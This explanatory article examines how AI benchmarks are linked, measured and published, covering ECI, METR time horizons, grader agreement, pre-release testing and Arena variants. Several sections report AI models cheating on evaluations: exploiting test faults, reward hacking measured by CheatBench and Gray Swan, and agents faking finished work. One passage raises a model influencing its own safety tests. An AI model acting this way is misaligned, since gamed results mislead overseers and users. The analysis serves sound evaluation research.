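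Good anchors are hard to keep because anchor questions have to stay in use for a long time, which gives them more chances to leak, and companies withdraw old models that serve as anchors. Artificial Analysis addressed the withdrawal problem in GDPval-AA, its test of professional tasks, in September 2026 by fixing the scale with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points. Evaluators can download this model, keep a copy and run it again years later. The scale of AA-Briefcase, however, depends on GPT-5.5, which only OpenAI can keep available.

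Even when the questions stay the same, a change in grading may mean that old and new scores need a new statistical link. In its August revision, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the language models that grade answers, and scores rose slightly while the rankings stayed much the same. After another grading change in November, it regraded every model on CritPt v2, its physics test. If the evaluator has kept the answers, regrading them is usually safest, because all the scores then follow the same rule and no statistical link is needed.

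### Two indices that link many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extends this approach to many benchmarks and models. The underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on one numerical scale. This lets researchers compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them.

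Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models. If every benchmark had the same slope, this would be the Rasch model. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the scores alone, without release dates or training compute. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information about capability.

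Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which tests machine learning on unusual tasks.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI is more precise than WeirdML but saturates sooner. Near a score of 50%, one ECI point is worth about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 2 on WeirdML. If each score has a standard error of 3 percentage points, that corresponds to about 0.6 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 1.5 on WeirdML. But at ECI 160, the expected score is 96% on ARC-AGI, compared with 76% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better for comparing models released around the same time, while WeirdML is better for connecting models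 released years apart.

The estimates remain quite uncertain. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3.1 Pro an ECI of 155, with an interval from 152.5 to 163. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. By that conversion, the task length at the top of the interval is about four times that at the bottom. Recent models share part of this uncertainty, because it concerns how far they all are from the two anchors. The difference between two of them may therefore be known more precisely than their separate intervals suggest.

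Inflated scores on the component benchmarks also carry over into ECI. Epoch AI says that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that there is some evidence of this happening more aggressively with open-weight models. Using its own tests and independent leaderboards helps Epoch AI offset selective reporting by developers, but even a careful independent run of a contaminated test gives an inflated score. If newer models have generally seen more of the old questions, some of that exposure will show up in the index as progress.

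The most debatable assumption is that one number can describe capability. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* objects that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, which makes no sense if difficulty has only one dimension. It instead estimates four skills for each model or person. The objection matters for linking because old benchmarks mostly contain short questions, while many new ones contain long tasks with software tools. A single scale assumes that models better at one kind of benchmark are also better at the other. Specialised models are an exception, and Epoch AI warns that they can get a low ECI even if they are very capable in their field.

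The units are also disputed. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using the scale to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of capability has a natural unit. ECI rises roughly linearly while METR's time horizon rises exponentially, and neither is obviously the true shape of progress.

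This criticism is right about absolute amounts of progress, but the index can still rank models, because stretching one part of the scale wouldn't change their order. Stretching could make steady progress look like an acceleration, though, so a claim that AI progress has sped up needs support from more than one kind of measurement.

Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, a model's ECI can change when new models or benchmarks arrive, even if nobody has retested the model. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes an alternative called ADeLe, which rates the demands of each question on 18 dimensions and scores models by the levels they can handle. Adding another model doesn't change the existing scores, and each score corresponds to a description of what the model can do. New questions can join the scale through ratings instead of through models tested on both old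 and new questions, so comparisons over time depend on the ratings staying consistent.

Artificial Analysis introduced its own linked scale, the Progress Index, alongside version 5 of the Intelligence Index in October 2026. The Intelligence Index remains the company's main measure of current models, while the Progress Index tracks change over time. IT之家 reports that the Progress Index covers the main language models released since November 2022 and draws on Epoch AI's method. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* defines it as an estimate of general capability across the company's own evaluations, based on item response theory, the family of statistical methods that includes the Rasch model.

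Artificial Analysis uses its own evaluations, which gives it more control over test conditions than Epoch AI has when it takes scores from developers' reports. But a single scale for general capability still requires assuming that different tests measure largely the same thing, and inflated scores can still distort the links between tests.

The Progress Index charts also show each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. On the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between its lowest and highest settings, while its cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. Some of the progress in the charts may come from higher spending per task. The company's separate charts of the cost of reaching a given level are more useful to someone with a fixed budget.

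## How informative are long, realistic and human-judged tasks?

Linked scales can keep old and new scores comparable, but they can't make the tests more like real work. Most reasoning benchmarks have used text-only tasks that experts can finish within several hours, that are easy to grade, and that experts still do better than AI. Epoch AI called this recipe obsolete in May 2026 and recommends that new benchmarks give up at least one of these four features.

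Dropping the requirement that tasks be text-only has the smallest drawbacks. Epoch AI's staff bought a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled the parts and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part was first used. The best models scored around 40%. People seemed able to do this in well under half an hour, though Epoch AI tested this only lightly. The answers are still easy to grade, and one person can build such a test in about a week. But a low score is harder to interpret, because a model may have misread the picture or reasoned badly about it.

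Longer tasks are much more expensive. An evaluator who wants to compare AI with people has to pay experts for days of work. A software project that takes an agent a week may still produce only a single pass or fail.

Tasks that experts can't do can still be easy to grade. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems collects mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. Such problems are hard to devise, and evaluators can't compare models' results with people's. If every model fails, evaluators can't tell how close any of them came. Optimisation tasks avoid this last problem because they measure degrees of success. PostTrainBench, for example, measures how well AI systems can improve a language model after its initial training, and scores can keep rising after they pass the human baseline.

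If evaluators give up easy grading, they can test AI systems on most professional work, including reports, articles and designs. They then need judges, whose time is expensive and who may disagree.

### How METR measures ability in hours

METR's time horizon gives up short tasks but keeps automatic grading. For the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks. AI agents then attempted the same tasks several times each. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs:

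probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human completion time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon. That corresponds to a b of about 0.86. A model with a two-hour horizon would then have these chances of success:

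| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the horizon as based on the longest task a model can complete. This description is convenient but misleading, because the model in the table completes some ten-hour tasks and fails some 24-minute ones. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model works, since an agent may finish in minutes a task that takes a person two hours. For a company that needs reliable results, the 24-minute figure is more relevant than the two-hour one.

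Hours are easier to understand than points on an abstract scale, but equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly as METR's model assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

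Fithian's result makes the early part of the trend look less impressive, because models could cross the flat stretch with a small gain in ability. It matters less for comparing two recent models that both have horizons of several hours.

The tasks also cover only software engineering and research, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges. METR tried to extend the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, but had to rely on less detailed data. A 12-hour horizon on these tasks is not evidence that a model can do 12 hours of a lawyer's or nurse's work.

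### When models outgrow the tasks

METR released its enlarged task suite at the end of January 2026. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already called the suite nearly saturated, a problem it shared with shorter benchmarks despite its long tasks.

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. A model with a true horizon of about 16 hours would pass about half of those five, and its score on them would have a standard error of 22 percentage points. On the curve above, the chance of success near the horizon falls by only 15 points each time the task length doubles, so those five tasks alone would leave the horizon uncertain by a factor of almost 3 in each direction. Results on shorter tasks help, but they are less informative when a model passes nearly all of them. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to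 55 hours.

Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty, because experts estimated most of the longest ones instead of measuring them. If those estimates were all double the true times, the horizons of the strongest models would also be roughly double their true values.

Analytical choices also matter more as the suite saturates. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how its statistical model limited extreme estimates. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier ones. This made the recent part of the trend less steep, even though no model had attempted a new task.

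Cheating caused a much larger problem in June. METR (2026) defines cheating on its suite as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had previously tested with the same harness. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

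An invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a model makes six attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. The middle columns of the table give its success rate under each rule and the horizon that rate would imply on the earlier curve. The last column gives the actual estimates that R&D World reports for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Horizon in the example | Estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
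|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 33% | 7 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 67% | 36 hours | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | 83% | 104 hours | Over 270 hours |

The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

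Which rule is best depends on the purpose. A customer who wants finished work has good reason to count cheating as failure. Someone assessing risk does not, because a model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure, which gives the lowest estimate, could understate the model's abilities.

### METR's newer tests

By September, METR was relying less on a single time horizon. METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over 10 business days to investigate whether it would greatly accelerate AI research. One task, based on a public competition to train a small language model quickly, gave Opus 5.5 a limited budget. Another tested how well it could evaluate conceptual arguments. Five tasks are far too few for a precise average, but each can provide evidence about a different skill.

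On 20 November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the words "and are getting harder to measure". It combined capability results with checks on their robustness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks much longer than those in the original suite.

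Progress continued along an exponential trend on tasks with automatic checks, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but they also rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. These verdicts are compatible only if the bar was lower than usefulness, which illustrates how much a human-judged result depends on the wording of the standard.

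The contrast between the two kinds of task matters because developers can train models extensively on work that software can check, and coding and mathematics have benefited most. Choosing a research direction provides much slower and less certain feedback, so an evaluator can't assume that a model with a long horizon in programming will be equally good at it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

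### When people set the standard

Software can pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. Maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that had passed SWE-bench's tests, for problems such as poor code quality and broken project conventions. The AI coding company Cognition built the FrontierCode benchmark to measure what those tests missed.

Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark tests whether a project's maintainer would merge a model's change. More than 20 open-source developers created the tasks from software they maintain, and *Introducing FrontierCode* says they spent over 40 hours on each. The grading criteria cover correctness, style, the quality of any new tests and whether the change stays within its intended scope. In version 2.0, which has 132 tasks, a change scores zero if it fails any check that would block a merge.

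According to IT之家, the maintainers score the changes themselves, but accounts of earlier versions suggest a more automatic process. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes hidden tests and a rubric that a maintainer wrote in advance, and Cognition describes a combination of software tests, rubrics and other verifiers. Repeated testing is much cheaper this way than if a maintainer had to read every answer. But the results can only be as good as the rubric, which may not cover a strange but excellent solution or an unfamiliar kind of mistake.

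The scores are imprecise despite the effort that went into the tasks. Four models scored between 25.2% and 28% on version 2.0, but each score has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points because there are only 132 tasks. If every task in version 2.0 also took 40 hours to create, the full set took about 5,300 hours of skilled work, and halving the standard error would take about 16,000 more hours.

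The official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad drew on decades of grading practice when they graded AI systems' solutions in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that law reviews, research conferences and short-story competitions could also be used to evaluate AI systems. But the olympiad has only six problems, so it can't distinguish well between two similar models, even with perfect grading.

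### How much do graders agree?

Suppose two maintainers each review the same 100 changes. They both accept 15, both reject 65 and disagree about 20. Agreement of 80% sounds good, but each maintainer rejects 75% of the changes, so they would often agree even if they made their decisions independently. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

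Chance agreement is 0.25² + 0.75², or 62.5%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.47. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, so the maintainers achieve a little less than half of the possible improvement over chance.

If one maintainer grades model A and the other grades model B, a difference in leniency may determine which model looks better. Having both maintainers grade both models removes most of this problem. Averaging grades from more people reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it can't remove a preference they all share, such as one for long and confident answers. Hiding the models' names at least prevents loyalty to a company from affecting the grades.

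Disagreement between raters also limits tests that use human ratings as the answer key. In one such test, from METR's November update, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. If two equally good human raters have a correlation of 0.5 and their errors are independent, even a model that gave every argument its ideal rating would have an expected correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71, with either rater. An evaluator has to know how much the raters agree before deciding that a correlation of 0.65 leaves much room for improvement.

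### Credit for unfinished work

A long task usually has many parts, and its score depends heavily on whether a model gets partial credit. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI systems use a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task.

An average score of 72.6% could describe very different performance. If a benchmark gives credit only for finished tasks, the model finished 72.6% of them. If it gives partial credit, the model might have finished that share and made no progress on the rest, or made good progress on every task and finished none.

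Suppose each task has ten equally weighted checkpoints and that passing one is independent of passing the others. A model that passes 72.6% of checkpoints would finish 4% of tasks, and one that passes 65.7% would finish 1.5%. The gap between the models would shrink from 7 points to under 3, although the better model would finish almost three times as many tasks. In practice, mistakes tend to occur together, so both models would probably finish more tasks than this.

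Partial credit is better for detecting progress on hard tasks, since a model's score rises if it improves from two checkpoints to eight. It is worse for predicting whether someone can use the result, because a tax return with nine correct sections and one serious mistake may be no more useful than a blank form.

OpenAI reported both a partial-credit score and a pass rate when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on the partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI also reported more than twice Fable's pass rate on Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark. A serious factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the main score for a piece of work on that benchmark to zero.

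The two models' scores on Agents' Last Exam also covered different sets of tasks. Astra's score used all 122, while Fable's used 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model was used. If Fable averaged 50% on those 113, including the other nine could raise or lower its score by up to 3.7 points. A 3.7-point gain would close most of the reported gap, but Fable would need a perfect score on all nine.

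### Testing people who use AI

Some questions about AI require evaluators to test people. A model may answer biology questions well without helping a beginner carry out an experiment, which also takes practical skill. To measure how much AI helps novices, an effect called uplift, researchers ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 of them. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet.

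The results came out in February 2026. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of laboratory tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the other group did. The groups were almost equal in size, and these percentages correspond to four people and five. The difference of 1.4 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the trial could not rule out either a large benefit from AI or a substantial disadvantage.

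The researchers got more information by combining the individual tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is compatible with a reduction of about a quarter, no effect or more than a doubling. AI may look useless if a report gives only the 5.2% and 6.6%, or clearly helpful if it gives only the 1.4.

A trial would need about 630 people, four times as many as this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. Recruiting them and supervising their laboratory work would also take longer. Newer models had already superseded the mid-2025 models used in this trial by the time its results appeared.

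The trial still gives better evidence about its own question than a written biology test could, because random assignment makes the two groups comparable and the participants had to carry out the tasks. Its results apply to the novices, tasks and models it studied, and provide little reassurance about experts or the models of late 2026.

### How often do models cheat?

Two organisations published cheating rates for AI models in autumn 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, created CheatBench to measure how often models take improper shortcuts. The security company Gray Swan tested for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a gap in the evaluation instead of doing the assigned task. The table combines figures from IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

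| Developer | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5: 11% | Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | – | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3: 39% | – |
| SpaceXAI | Grok: 78% | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini: 75% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek: 75% | – |

Claude Opus 5.5 is the only model that clearly appears in both columns. IT Brew gives no version numbers for Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek, and two versions of a model can behave very differently. We therefore can't conclude that Grok cheats less in Gray Swan's tests than in CheatBench, or infer anything from Grok and Gemini changing places.

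Even the two figures for Opus 5.5 are compatible, because the organisations used different scenarios and may have used different criteria to separate clever solutions from forbidden ones. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one and never in the others would score 4%. The rate for Opus 5.5 could come almost entirely from one scenario, and a different selection of 25 might easily give 0% or 8%.

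OpenAI's models took the first four places in Gray Swan's ranking, but IT Brew reports that Muse Spark 1.3 was second on CheatBench with a rate of 39%. Either CheatBench's ranking did not yet include OpenAI's best-behaved models, or those models cheated much more often in its scenarios. The two explanations would have very different implications for a company choosing a model.

Instructions can also change cheating rates. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes manage the problem effectively, and METR also believes that prompts affect how much cheating it observes. A cheating rate therefore describes a model under particular instructions and situations. The safest conclusion from the two tests is that Opus 5.5 cheated far less often than the tested versions of Grok and Gemini, because small differences in scenarios can't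 easily explain such large gaps.

### Does realism make a score valid?

Realistic tasks can also reward work that only looks finished. Mazeika's team first noticed such shortcuts in the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects. An agent might produce a picture that looks like a view of a 3D model without building the model. The best agents now do passable work on about a fifth of the projects, up from 2.5% a year earlier. That figure is meaningful only if graders check what a client would actually receive. More realistic projects make this harder because they offer more ways to fake the work convincingly.

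OpenAI has measured its agents' success on its own researchers' work. By October 2026, the agents independently completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures put the 50% horizon somewhere between two and three hours.

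METR's tests suggest a much longer horizon. Even the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours. At that horizon, the model would succeed on about 76% of three-hour tasks if the earlier curve applied to it, and OpenAI had newer models by October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that benchmark-based horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He attributes this to task selection, since benchmarks favour work with a clear pass or fail.

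Naam is right that METR's horizon poorly predicts how often an agent will finish a researcher's task. But OpenAI's figures don't measure performance at a fixed level of difficulty, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. iXBT notes OpenAI's warning that these choices may have changed as the models improved. The figures understate progress if researchers now hand over harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid the agents' weaknesses.

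Success rates vary widely with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of models, but on only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and evaluation. With equal numbers of both, the average would be 54%. If three-quarters of the tasks were monitoring, it would be 66.5%, even though the agents were no better at either job. The comparison with March holds task length roughly constant, but not the type of work.

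Even real tasks therefore do not guarantee a valid evaluation. OpenAI's overall rate supports a claim about the work its researchers delegated that month, and METR's horizon supports one about well-specified software tasks. To predict how an agent would perform in an accounting firm, an evaluator would need a representative sample of that firm's work and a standard for acceptable work.

Realistic tasks also make failures hard to diagnose. When an agent fails a day-long project, it may have misunderstood the request, lost track of its plan, reasoned badly or struggled with the software. Epoch AI argues that reasoning benchmarks are still useful because a short test can isolate one of these weaknesses. The long project can then show whether fixing that weakness improves the finished work.

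## What happens to each kind of evaluation before a model release?

A day-long task or an expert panel can show things about a model that a quick test misses, but both take time, and the model is still changing in the weeks before a launch. An evaluator can rerun a quick automatic test on each new version, but a two-week test may be only half finished when the developer moves on to the next one.

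Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, its report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how one company handles a release. During training, Anthropic tested several saved versions of the model, called snapshots. Some had gone through safety training, while others were "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Anthropic then tested the final candidate. Specialist teams reported on dangerous capabilities, another team criticised their report, and the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safeguards the model needed. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, also examined the model.

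The stages affect quick and slow tests differently.

| Stage | Quick automatic test | Slow or human-judged test |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots during training | The developer can run it on every snapshot | The developer has to choose one or two snapshots |
| Final candidate | The developer reruns it within hours | Testers may still be working on an earlier snapshot |
| External access | Outsiders can check a score in a day | The access period limits the number of tasks and attempts |
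| Decision | Scores for the final version are ready | Decision-makers may have only partial results |
| Published report | The score describes the released model | The result may describe an earlier snapshot or come out later |
| After release | Anyone with access to the items can repeat it | Evaluators have more time, but the launch has already happened |

Suppose a developer chooses its final candidate seven days before launch. An evaluator could run GPQA Diamond on it dozens of times in that week. But METR's time-horizon evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks. If one takes two weeks, the evaluator must either test an earlier snapshot or finish a week after launch.

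Testing earlier snapshots matters because later ones aren't better at everything. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4.6 did better on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others did better on cyber or autonomy tests. For dangerous capabilities, it therefore counted the highest score any snapshot achieved. Most of the other scores in the system card come from the released model.

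Published testing times range from days to weeks. METR spent 10 business days testing Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI issued its first public warning about GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities after a few days of internal tests, and confirmed the danger 25 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days after that.

Companies also have commercial reasons to hurry. When OpenAI paused some model work in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put it on a different release schedule from Anthropic while both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic says it used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluations "under time pressure". A model with harmful goals could use such work to influence its results. Anthropic considered this risk small, partly because it had found no evidence of such goals,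 but this reasoning is somewhat circular if the model had helped to debug the tests that looked for them.

System cards can also change after the launch. In February, Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0% after better software caught three more cases of cheating. In March, it found 11 improper solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. When it reran those problems with the leaked answers blocked, the model still solved eight. OpenAI (2026) updated some of GPT-6 Astra's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as people intend, and added the new results to the system card 19 days after the launch.

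### Picking the best score

Developers choose which scores to publish, and this can make a model look better than it is even if every published score is genuine. Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants of a model and scores each with a standard error of 2 points. If the chance errors are independent, some variants will score too high and others too low. By publishing only the best score, the developer overstates that variant's ability by an average of

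c × SE

where c is the expected maximum of that many random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws, c is 1.54, so the best variant is expected to look about 3 points too good.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess in the best score (standard error of 2 points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

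The best variant's score is too high by an amount that grows slowly with the number of variants tested but in proportion to the standard error. On a test of 66 long tasks with a standard error of 6 points, the best of ten variants would score about 9 points too high. Clean evaluations make it easy to test many variants, while luck affects each score more on small robust evaluations.

The developer can correct for this by testing the chosen variant again on new questions and publishing only the second score. Retesting on the same questions is less effective, because the variant may happen to suit them.

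Choosing among benchmarks has a similar effect. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, and the standard error of each difference is 2 points. By chance, its model will lead on about ten of them, with an average lead of 1.6 points. If the company shows only those ten in its announcement, its model will appear consistently better than the rival, although the two are equally good.

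After choosing the benchmarks, a developer still has to choose the settings. The Opus 4.6 system card gives alternative figures for three benchmarks, so readers can see how much the settings affect the scores.

| Benchmark | Figures in the main table | Alternative figure | Effect of using the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (use of software tools) | Opus 4.6: 59.5%; GPT-5.2: 60.6%; Opus 4.5: 62.3% | Opus 4.6: 62.7% at a lower effort setting | Opus 4.6 moves from behind both models to ahead of both |
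| SWE-bench Verified | Opus 4.6: 80.8%; Opus 4.5: 80.9% | Opus 4.6: 81.4% with a modified prompt | Opus 4.6 moves ahead of its predecessor |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Opus 4.6: 65.4%; GPT-5.2: 64.7% with OpenAI's harness | GPT-5.2-Codex: 57.5% with the harness used for Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6's lead grows from 0.7 points to 7.9 |

In all three cases, Anthropic put the figures less flattering to its new model in the main table. A company that wanted to impress could have put the more flattering figures there without running more tests or changing any results.

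By contrast, when Anthropic takes the highest dangerous-capability score from any snapshot, luck tends to make the model look more dangerous than it is. This bias is reasonable if missing a danger is worse than adding an unnecessary safeguard.

### Private variants on Arena

Before a launch, developers can test anonymous variants of a model in Arena's public votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google in data collected between January and March 2025. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's vision leaderboard, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models on Arena.

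The group tested the effect by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise, since the standard error of the difference was about 15 points. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose to publish only the higher score benefits from that noise.

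Two variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is more than twice its standard error, so the higher-scoring variant was probably better at pleasing Arena's voters.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated the best score from a family of variants, but they reported the results inconsistently. They give a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in the main text, and about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending Arena, objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the scores would vary. In its own analysis, Arena found an advantage of about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

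The formula for the best of several scores supports Arena on this point. With 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. Picking the best of 20 variants would gain 50 points only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is much larger than the standard error, so most of the variation would have to come from real differences between the variants.

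Arena argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best variant. This is a good defence if the developer releases that variant and Arena's voters want the same things as the developer's customers. Even then, early ratings can be off by more than 11 points. The Cohere variants had standard errors of about 11 points, and at that level of noise the best of 27 identical models would be rated about 22 points too high. New votes gradually correct the error, but only after the launch-day headlines have appeared. For example, if a rating is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 9,000 unbiased votes reduce the expected error to under 3 points.

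Private testing also gives companies data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues found that raising Arena's share of the training data from 0% to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain in Arena's human votes. The result is still evidence that developers can train for this style of question without making a model better in general.

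Arena later changed some of its rules. It first promised to mark scores as provisional until they had 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the rules of Arena (2026), any score based on pre-release votes stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If Arena ranks a model before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the versions differ.

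The new rules address lucky early votes and mismatched versions. But developers can still test several private variants, and Arena shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score permanently and setting a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

### When a safety test no longer rules anything out

Companies often use safety tests to show that a model can't do something dangerous, rather than to rank models. A low score is good evidence of this if the test is valid and the testers get the model's best performance. A high score shows that the model can pass the test, but doing real harm may take skills that the test leaves out.

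OpenAI used low results in this way for GPT-5.6. The models could find software flaws and write parts of attacks, but in tests they couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target without help. OpenAI therefore put them below Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company responds to dangerous capabilities.

Failures are weaker evidence when testers make few attempts. A model that would succeed at an attack 5% of the time has a 21% chance of failing 30 times in a row. Better tools can also reveal abilities that ordinary tests miss. On one of Anthropic's automated research tasks, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental harness as with the standard one.

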